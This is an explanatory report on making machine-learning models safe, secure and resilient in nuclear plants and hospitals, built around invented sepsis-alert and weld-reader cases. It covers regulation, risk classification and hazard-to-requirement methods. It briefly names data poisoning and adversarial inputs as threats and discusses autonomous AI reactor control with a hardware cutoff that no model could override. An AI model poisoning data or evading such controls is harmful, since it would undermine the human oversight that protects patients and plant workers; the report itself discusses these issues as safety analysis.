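# Safe, secure and resilient machine learning in nuclear plants and hospitals

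## What safe, secure and resilient mean for a learned model

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Examples include spam filters, speech recognition and a growing number of tools in places where a failure can kill, such as hospitals and nuclear power plants. Both industries have long-tested methods for making dangerous equipment safe enough to use. Those methods were developed for machines that their makers rarely changed and whose workings an engineer could read from a diagram. A learned model has no such diagram, and its makers may want to change it often.

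Two invented cases with fixed numbers make the industries easier to compare. The sepsis alert is a model that processes patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals that use it admit 50,000 patients a year, 3,000 of whom have sepsis. The weld reader is a model that processes ultrasonic scans of reactor welds (recordings of sound echoing inside the metal) and flags possible flaws for a human inspector. Its site has five real flaws a year. The weld reader resembles real systems. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states that engineers have successfully used learned models on inspection data. Most of those data show no flaw, and the model picks out the areas that deserve an inspector's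 attention.

### How a learned model works and goes wrong

Developers of the hypothetical weld reader would start with many old scans, each with a label recording an expert's judgment of whether the weld had a flaw. During training, the program repeatedly computes an answer for a scan, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. A large model has millions of these numbers. After many rounds, they define a mapping from scans to answers that the program can apply to new scans. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as supervised learning. Other methods find patterns in data without labels, or learn by trial and error.

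Developers next test the model on independent data, which played no part in training, because a model can do very well on its training examples just by fitting their quirks. One measure is sensitivity, the share of real cases, such as sepsis or weld flaws, that the model detects. Developers also count false alarms, because a model that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

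The score does not show how the model reached its answers, and reading the code does not help much. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most image readers, the code is mostly plain arithmetic. Everything specific to welds or sepsis is in the trained numbers, and an engineer who inspects them will not usually find one that stands for "crack". The IAEA observes that the internal logic of such networks becomes too obscure to monitor directly, which leaves engineers to judge them by performance and other indirect evidence. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) contrast this with a control room, where operators can memorise the logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions.

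Suppose that most of the flawed welds in the training data were imaged on one scanner, which leaves a faint streak on its images. The invented weld reader might learn to treat the streak as a sign of a flaw. It would pass a test on scans from the same data, and a line-by-line review of the program would find nothing wrong, but it would fail at a site with a different scanner. According to the IAEA, performance should generally get worse the further the input departs from the training data. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a similar case, in which a developer takes a model that inspects one type of metal weld and applies it to another type in another environment. Whether the model still works depends heavily on its training data.

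A model that stays where it is can also lose accuracy through drift, a change over time in the data or in what they mean. The three nuclear regulators separate data drift, where the original data no longer represent what the model receives in operation, from model drift, where the model no longer matches the thing it is supposed to represent. If the hospitals with the invented sepsis alert bought a blood analyser that reports slightly higher values, that would be data drift. If their doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, the same patient with the same readings might now count as a case, and that would be model drift. The software would be unchanged in both cases. Retraining on fresh data is the obvious repair, but the model then needs to be tested again because, the regulators caution, retraining can introduce new biases or make the model fit the new data too closely.

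### Three words and how they conflict

Official definitions of safe, secure and resilient differ slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses an international standard's definition of safety, which says that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. The National Academies make safety measurable by defining it in terms of risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. On this view nothing is perfectly safe, and an aircraft can be safe enough for an air force but not for an airline. In short, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people when a system works, fails or is accidentally misused.

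Nuclear engineers pursue safety through defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one of them. Medical regulators consider safety together with effectiveness, which matters for software that only gives advice. A sepsis warning system cannot directly injure a patient, but one that misses most cases is ineffective, and it is also unsafe if doctors have come to assume that no warning means no sepsis.

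Security is protection against people who try to steal, disable or alter a system, its data or its outputs. It differs from safety in that the harm is intended. The concerns NIST lists for AI include adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker shapes to provoke a wrong answer), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model trains on) and theft of the model itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of Congress, explains that US law now requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after sale. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider the security problems of AI at least as serious as those of existing software, partly because so many systems contain data and code from outside sources.

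Resilience is the least settled of the three terms. It is the ability of a plant or hospital to keep its vital functions going when a system fails or conditions change, and to recover. NIST applies the word both to AI systems and to the settings around them, asks that they "degrade safely and gracefully", and treats resilience as part of security. For a hospital ward, the resilience of the whole setting matters more than that of the model alone. The invented sepsis alert could be down for a whole night without harm if the nurses still took and read the patients' vital signs. If they had stopped, a model that restarted within minutes would not make the ward resilient. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for NIST guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs the guidance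 should address. It also lists reconciling key terms across fields, so the terms are not yet settled.

The three aims can conflict. Isolating a system from outside networks protects it from attack, and the nuclear regulators call isolation a key safety and security principle. But a faulty model on an isolated network takes longer to fix, and the invented weld reader would keep missing flaws in the meantime, which makes the plant less safe. Strict login rules on the invented sepsis alert would keep out intruders, but they would also make the hospital less resilient by locking out a temporary nurse called in because its other systems were down. Safety can also conflict with resilience, because a good alert protects patients on ordinary days while staff slowly lose the habit of spotting sepsis unaided. NIST concludes that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that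 the choice still depends on what people in that setting value. Its examples concern privacy, accuracy and how well people can interpret a model, but the conclusion applies here too.

### Who regulates

In nuclear power much of that choice falls first to the licensee, the organisation licensed to run a nuclear site and legally answerable for its safety. The licensee then has to satisfy a national regulator: the NRC in the United States, ONR in the United Kingdom, the CNSC in Canada. Their frameworks differ, and when one of them accepts a use of AI the others need not follow. The NRC began a review of its own rules in June 2023. It went through its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and in October 2024 it reported that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification might help. (Its web pages now speak of "super intelligence". An executive order of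 29 September 2026 told US agencies to make the change, and according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.)

Device regulators deal mainly with the maker of a product, and less with the hospital that uses it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate and Class III for high. Most AI devices so far fall in Class II, the Congressional Research Service reports, and their makers usually have to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Some hospital software falls outside FDA regulation, including administrative programs and some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can review the basis of its advice themselves.

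The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, which works poorly for software that drifts and needs retraining. In 2022 Congress therefore gave legal force to the predetermined change control plan. The FDA approves this plan along with the device, and it lists changes the maker may later make without a new application.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices as well as drugs. With the FDA and Health Canada, it has set out ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices. The maker of a device above the lowest risk class generally has to satisfy a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a member state, before it can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the bloc.

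The nuclear regulators' joint paper of September 2024 has much weaker standing than any of this. Its principal authors were Kevin Lee of the CNSC, Andrew White and Daniel Finnigan of ONR, and Matt Dennis of the NRC. Its disclaimer states that it should not be treated as requirements or guidance, so a licensee cannot comply with it or breach it. The paper offers a shared way of thinking. It sorts uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious its failure would be, states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and advises designers to build protection around the model.

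The paper calls the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry, and says that standards written for nuclear AI are unlikely to arrive in the near future. Until then, it recommends that licensees start from the existing nuclear standards and work out where a learned model does not fit. The IAEA has since scheduled a *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations* for the week of 30 November 2026, which draws on a working group of 30 member states. The meeting's topics include how to classify AI applications by their importance to safety.

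### What plants and hospitals use now

In September 2025 the IAEA still described most proposed uses of AI at nuclear plants as pilots. AI tools for working with documents have since spread quickly in the United States. In August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies opened an assistant called NIVA to the whole US fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Staff use it to search operating records and technical documents. Constellation Energy, an early user, runs 21 reactors at 12 plants and generates about a third of the country's nuclear power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reported in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* that AI had been offered for operations at nearly all 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them.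 FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a government trial in which AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks.

These tools process documents and do not operate the plant's controls. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time. He has a product to sell and a cautious industry to reassure, but the tools now on offer are consistent with his view. One model more closely tied to reactor operation predicts how much moisture the steam carries out of a boiling water reactor, where too much can damage the turbine and raise workers' radiation exposure. The IAEA reports that the model already helps to plan fuel loading and schedule operations, so its output affects the plant only through those plans.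 AI's role may change, as Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chipmaker Nvidia towards a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, the trade magazine POWER reported in February 2026.

Learned models are already part of medical equipment. FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. According to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 1,230 of the devices belong to radiology and 154 to cardiology, and FDA authorised 335 in 2025, up from 6 in 2015. The list counts authorisations, not the hospitals that use a device, and IntuitionLabs points out that FDA cautions that it is not comprehensive. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The nuclear industry, though more cautious, does use it in NIVA, but away from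 the reactor.

The two industries also learn about their mistakes at very different speeds. Nuclear power has few sites, its serious failures are rare, and its plants last for decades. US reactors averaged 42 years of age in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Slashdot, and nearly all had extended licences. Such a plant is likely to outlast several generations of its software. Medicine has many patients and vendors, and outcomes arrive within days. The FDA's list of AI authorisations already included more than a thousand devices in July 2025, when GE HealthCare topped it with 100, as Imaging Technology News' *GE Healthcare Tops FDA List of AI Authorizations* (2025) reported. A hospital may therefore run models from several makers at once, each with its own training data and update schedule.

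In the invented cases, the hospitals with the sepsis alert see about eight cases of sepsis a day. The site with the weld reader would take 600 years to encounter as many real flaws as those hospitals see sepsis cases in one year. If drift lowered the sensitivity of both models by ten percentage points, the sepsis alert would miss 300 more patients a year, and a hospital that checks its records would have a good chance of noticing within weeks. The weld reader would miss one more flaw every two years, which nobody at the site could distinguish from bad luck.

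## Deciding what the model may do

Before anyone sets an accuracy target, someone has to decide what a model's output may be used for. A program that predicts pump failures could help a planner order spare parts, or it could switch the pumps off by itself. Switching the pumps off needs far more proof, even if the software is the same. The decision depends mostly on how much harm a wrong output could do, and whether a person has the time and the ability to stop it. Even with plenty of time, an operator still cannot check a prediction if nothing else in the plant gives evidence about that pump.

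### The four-region chart

The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC plots how much a failure would matter for safety or security against the model's autonomy. Autonomy runs from models that inform a person's decision to models that act with little or no human involvement.

| | A person decides with the model's help | The model decides, and a person at most supervises |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection of the plant |
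| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the most freedom in how to deploy the model | Region 2: more need to maintain the model, less time to step in |

An autonomous system, as the term is used here, responds to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle. A conventional protection system is automatic but not autonomous, because it follows a rule written in advance, such as shutting down a reactor when a measurement crosses a fixed limit.

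In region three, a person has time to check the model's output before anyone acts on it. An error that slips through could still do serious damage, so the regulators want a robust check. They also warn of common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate protections at once, for instance when several reactors use the same model. In region four, a person might in principle be able to check the output, but not soon enough. The designer then has to depend on the model working, or surround it with sturdier equipment that can cope when it does not. The regulators add that for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

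The lower half of the chart is less safe than it looks. In the regulators' example, a model analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine, which turns steam into electricity and is not part of the reactor, to find maintenance jobs the plant could skip. If it recommends skipping too many, the turbine shuts itself down unnecessarily more often. Some of those shutdowns force the reactor to shut down as well, and each time the reactor's protection system has to work. Twice as many reactor shutdowns would give that system twice as many chances to fail. The model's advice therefore affects the reactor even though the model isn't connected to it. Whoever classifies a model has to consider what people will do with its output and what that will lead to.

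Sometimes the same reasoning favours AI. Workers handle radioactive material in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall. A machine doing this work could conceivably damage the box, but the regulators note this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

### Nuclear categories and device classes

The chart has no legal force, and nuclear plants already sort their functions more formally. The international standard IEC 61226, which covers instrumentation, control and electrical systems, defines three categories. Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, have a principal role in keeping an accident from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions complement them, and Category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. Engineers categorise the function first. Its category determines the equipment's class,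 which determines how rigorous the design and the evidence must be. A learned model therefore has no category of its own, and one that performed a Category A function would have to meet the plant's strictest requirements. For software tools, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest asking whether the tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means.

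The FDA assigns medical devices to one of three classes based on their intended use and risk. Class I devices must meet general controls, such as registration and proper labelling, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, which can include performance tests. Class III devices normally need full premarket approval, with evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III, but its maker can ask the FDA to place it in a lower class if its risk is low or moderate.

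A nuclear category applies to a job in a particular plant, while an FDA class applies to a product and the use its maker claims for it. If a hospital drops a human check that the maker had counted on, the risk rises but the class stays the same.

### Clinical software that the FDA does not review

Some clinical software never enters a class, because a US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes it from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet all of these criteria:

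1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

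One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. If the same program predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it as a device.

Before 2026 the agency considered automation and time pressure under the third criterion. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it expects to be worse when people have no time to consider anything else. On 6 January 2026 it moved both factors to the fourth criterion. It also announced that it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

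A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) welcomes the change because companies will be able to bring products to market faster and more cheaply. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) argues that the old worry was overdone. It points out that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA still supports its concern with one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) objects that the guidance lets more sophisticated software operate without oversight if it explains its recommendations well enough, although the quality of explanations will vary in practice. An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

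Both sides make the change sound bigger than it is, at least for urgent software. The Mondaq commentary treats the two factors as gone and does not mention that they reappear under the fourth criterion. Since software must meet all four criteria, an urgent alert that fails the fourth is still a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency has not changed its overall approach to time-critical software and still has not defined "time-critical". The change does allow more slower software that gives a single answer. A doctor has time to check such an answer, so the choice is at least consistent with the nuclear regulators' chart, but it relies on doctors doing the check. Cooley is right that one old article is weak support, but that does not show that the bias is rare.

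### The EU AI Act after the digital omnibus

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds to the rules for particular products. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to systems it calls high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that an outside body must assess under EU law, or a safety component of one. Most AI medical devices qualify this way. A system can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes critical infrastructure.

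In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, device makers are still regulated under both the Act and product law, which they had hoped to avoid. The European Commission may, however, lift particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

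National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For medical devices and other regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

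For critical infrastructure, the list covers "safety components" in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The omnibus narrowed that term, so a system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only optimises performance or saves effort does not count. In draft examples, the European Commission excludes predictive maintenance from the high-risk group because it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can run safely without it.

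That is hard to reconcile with the turbine model, which also analyses maintenance data but could still place more demands on a reactor's protection. The Commission looks for a direct safety function, while the nuclear regulators consider all the consequences, however indirect. None of the Commission's examples is nuclear, and a licensee whose model is not classed as high-risk under EU rules still knows very little about whether its own regulator will accept it.

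### Is paperwork low risk?

The nuclear industry has taken up AI for documents first, probably because documents seem to belong in region one. They do not move any valves, and somebody reads them before anything happens. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, AI Now Institute, 2025) disputes that they belong there, at least for the documents that plants need to get a licence.

Their argument starts from the purpose of a licence application. A licensee has to identify what could go wrong at its plant, analyse how likely and how serious each event would be, compare designs, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In Britain it records this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. The document matters because writing it requires the people responsible for a danger to understand that danger. If a language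 model produces the text, the licensee may have a good safety case that nobody on its staff could have written. The text may also contain small errors that look compliant and carry over into the design.

They cite a 2024 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. Those models are several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how often a drafting tool makes mistakes in late 2026. They also cite a March 2025 review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA, which is less dated because it is partly about people. Graydon and Lehman found no study of how automation affects the performance of those who supervise this kind of work, and warned that the change in the human's role "might set the human up to fail". A more accurate model does not remove that problem, and may make it worse if reviewers come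 to expect drafts without errors.

Nuclear history gives the argument some support. In 1975 a government study ranked the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island among the most probable. Even so, the operators there in 1979 lacked the information and training to interpret a series of minor faults. They deliberately suspended their most essential safety system, and part of the core melted. Planning mistakes can also last a long time. Verma and Williams (2025) recall that planners at Fukushima Daiichi settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began. Both choices made the 2011 accident worse.

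Supporters of AI drafting reply that people remain in charge of the judgements that matter, and that the present process wastes experts' time. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), researchers at two US national laboratories, make this case in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. They cite the reactor company NuScale, which spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on one design application, and attribute much of that cost to the thousands of formal questions that pass between an applicant and the NRC. They propose that AI agents on each side exchange structured, logged messages, so that anyone can trace an error to the step that caused it, while people keep the safety-significant decisions. They estimate that this would cut the cost of a review from $89 million to $21–44 million, and its length from 42 months to 15. These are projections from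 past NRC documents and a pilot system, and no reactor has yet gone through the process.

In a more concrete example, the government trial used AI to turn an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day. This partly answers Guerra and Khlaaf's objection, because the reasoning came before the drafting. But the speed and page count do not show how many errors the draft contained or how much work an expert would need to find them, and a conversion can drop an assumption on which the whole analysis depends.

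AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that the US government should go further and ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. That seems too broad, since it would treat reformatting a table the same as inventing a safety argument. But the industry's habit of calling all of this work paperwork is too loose. A tool that finds an old maintenance record, for someone who then reads the record, belongs in region one. A tool that writes part of a safety case belongs in region three, where the check has to be robust, and the reviewer would need to be able to rebuild the argument without the draft. That takes time, and reviewers are getting less of it because a May 2025 executive order gives the NRC at most 18 months to make a final decision on any new reactor, however unfamiliar its design.

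### Putting a model at the controls

Some proposals start in region four. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented one, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), at a conference in Shanghai. According to *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026), ADANES would use AI from design to decommissioning. The plan has five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical system, coordination between AI agents, and "continuous evolution". Zaremba objects that the opacity of today's large language models conflicts with nuclear safety requirements.

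The control layer is the clearest case for region four, but the last layer may be harder to approve. If "continuous evolution" means that the models keep learning in service, the system running a year later would differ from the one a regulator assessed. In an accelerator-driven reactor, a particle beam sustains the chain reaction, so cutting the beam stops it, though the fuel still needs cooling. A simple beam switch that no model could override may therefore limit the harm from a bad decision. ADANES is still a plan, and its developers intend to build a platform to verify the engineering.

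404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a US Energy Department presentation which estimated that future AI-controlled plants would need less than five per cent "human intervention during normal operations". The estimate excludes abnormal operations, when a person would have to take over a plant they had rarely operated.

### Classifying the two invented cases

The first question about the invented weld reader is what happens if it is wrong. A false alarm wastes some of an inspector's time. A missed flaw could grow until a weld in the reactor's cooling system leaks or breaks, so the model belongs in the upper half of the chart. The next question is who could catch the error, and when. Inspectors usually scan welds while the reactor is shut down and have hours or days to study the images before it restarts, which suggests region three.

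It is in region three, though, only if the inspector also reads the scans that the model did not flag. Suppose the model misses one flaw in ten, which at this site means one every two years. If an inspector who reads every scan finds four out of five of those, both will miss one flaw every ten years. If the inspector looks only at flagged areas, every flaw the model misses will go undetected. An inspector would still be involved, but unflagged welds would be accepted on the model's output alone, which puts this arrangement in region four.

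IEC 61226 does not settle the matter, because the weld reader inspects the plant and is not part of its control systems. The EU rules do not settle it either, because the weld reader resembles two of the Commission's draft examples, which reach opposite conclusions. In one, a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges has a safety function because its failure could leave a danger unnoticed. In the other, patrol robots in heating plants have none because they can only detect problems. The argument that the weld reader is just one precaution among several would be plausible while an inspector read every scan, but much weaker once that stopped.

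The hypothetical sepsis alert is also in the upper half, since a missed case can kill a patient. It falls in region three because a nurse who gets a warning can examine the patient before anyone gives a drug. But a missed case produces no warning, so nurses would find it only on their ordinary rounds.

A sepsis alert might pass the FDA's first criterion if it used only occasional blood tests and vital signs, but the agency counts even hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern. It passes the second criterion but fails the third because it points to a specific condition, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. Failing one is enough to make it a medical device. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The alert would probably be in Class II, like most AI devices. In the EU it would probably count as high-risk, with the AI Act's duties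 applying from August 2028.

Now suppose its maker lets it order antibiotics without anyone's approval. It would move to region four on the chart. The FDA already considered it a device, but this would be a new use, and it would start in Class III if nothing comparable were on the market. The EU would still label it high-risk.

A hospital could also remove the check by cutting back the nurses' rounds because the alert works so well. The software, its FDA class and its EU label would stay the same, but every patient whose sepsis the alert missed would then depend on somebody noticing by chance.

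## Turning hazards into requirements for the model and its data

The developers of the invented weld reader know from its place in region three of the nuclear regulators' chart that somebody must check its output thoroughly. They still need to work out how many flaws the model can be allowed to miss and which scans they should train it on. To do this, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards. They ask what could cause it, what part the model would play, and how often the plant or hospital could tolerate that.

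### Hazard analysis

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, a risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The maker lists the hazards and the situations that expose someone to them, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds controls where the risk is too high. It then decides whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Once the device is on sale, the maker monitors whether the controls work.

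For the hypothetical sepsis alert, one chain of events might begin with a patient whose blood results are late. The model gives a low score, no warning appears, and a nurse takes that as reassurance. Treatment starts hours late and the patient goes into septic shock, in which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure. The severity is clear, since more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The probability is much harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the laboratory and the nurse. Another chain begins with false alarms, which teach staff to ignore the alert. Making the model more sensitive would interrupt the first chain but make the second more likely.

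The British standards body BSI and its US partner AAMI wrote BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying the standard to machine learning. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) explains that the guide leaves the process unchanged and adds examples of hazards and ways to reduce them. An international version, ISO/TS 24971-2, followed in June 2026. Its final draft (ISO, 2026) advises makers to fix the acceptance criteria for a device before developing it, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. For example, a team that has already measured 80% sensitivity can easily justify accepting 80%.

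Neither guide supplies the number. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the new document's table of hazards but finds that it rarely specifies how much makers should worry about a hazard or how to measure it. The document also excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF does not consider that boundary firm, since a maker can restrict a language model to choosing between a few categories, much like an ordinary classifier.

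Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) argue in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* that approaches like these pay too little attention to how clinicians interpret and act on a model's output. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats the clinician and the software as parts of one control loop. For each action in the loop, the analyst asks what would happen if it were done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. This method is good at finding hazards such as a nurse taking a missing alert to mean the patient is safe. The criticism is slightly unfair to the medical guidance, which does list over-trust as a hazard. Hagiwara and colleagues also leave data quality and algorithm failures out of their analysis, so a maker would need both approaches.

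### From a hazard to a property of the model

The University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components, known as AMLAS, connects this kind of analysis to the model's development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping:** engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet, given the other equipment and the people who check it.
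2. **Requirements:** they translate these into properties of the model that somebody can measure.
3. **Data:** they specify the data the model needs, then collect and check them.
4. **Learning:** developers train several candidate models, choose one and record why.
5. **Verification:** people sufficiently independent of the developers test it on data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment:** engineers install the model and test it as part of the whole system.

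A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For instance, if a model does badly on images with bright sunlight, the team may have to collect more of them. Each stage also produces part of the safety case.

The second stage turns "must be safe" into requirements that can be tested. In one of the York examples, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. The box the model draws around a person may therefore be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The model must also detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and cope with different lighting and poses. Each step can leave out part of what safety requires. For example, a model could meet the box requirement and still miss a child behind a parked car.

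The 0.93 is only an illustration. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of the existing system, established standards, or the judgement of people who know the setting.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They defined four hazardous choices, such as leaving a patient with low blood pressure almost untreated, and retrained the model with a penalty for each. The retrained model recommended one of these choices at 1.9% of 984,269 points in past patients' records, compared with 2.2% for the clinicians who had treated them.

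This shows that developers can train a model to avoid a hazard once someone has defined it. The definitions themselves were uncertain, partly because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, so the researchers had to test a range. By their definition, clinicians acted unsafely in more than half of the cases of low blood pressure. The researchers suggest that some doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the requirement classed some sound decisions as dangerous, and the model learned to avoid those too.

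### From a tolerable failure rate to a target

Suppose the licensee with the hypothetical weld reader will tolerate one missed flaw in 20 years. At five real flaws a year, the site would have 100 in that time, so the model and the inspector together may miss 1 in 100. If their misses were independent, the chance of both missing the same flaw would be the product of their miss rates. Each could then miss 1 in 10 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the model would need a sensitivity of 90%.

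The model's target miss rate depends on the inspector's. If the inspector misses 1 flaw in 5, the model could miss no more than 1 in 20. If the inspector looked only at areas the model flagged, their miss rates would roughly add instead of multiplying, and their sum could be no more than about 1 in 100. The target for the pair is a long-run average, so even if they met it exactly, about a quarter of 20-year periods would contain two or more misses.

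*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to an aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead as the plane taxis, and a neural network detects "No Entry" signs so the system can warn the crew. Failure to warn counts as minor because the pilots are also watching, and aviation rules allow such a failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause the failure, to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The sign detector's share is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

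The detector gets 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai assumes that the network has the same chance of success on every image, independently of the others. The binomial formula then gives the probability of seven or more misses in 12:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here m is the share of images in which the network misses the sign, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result stays within the limit if m is at most about 12.4%. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 10%. With a network that misses the sign in one image in ten, the detector would fail about once in 20,000 operations, which is within the limit of once in 5,000.

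The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. They come from one camera within seconds of each other, and fog that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 succeed or fail together, the detector would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but replies that the assumption is needed only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that 90% per image is not enough by itself, and that the requirement for whole signs is what protects the aircraft. The weld reader's 1 in 10 has the same weakness, since a faint flaw may be hard for both the model and the inspector to see.

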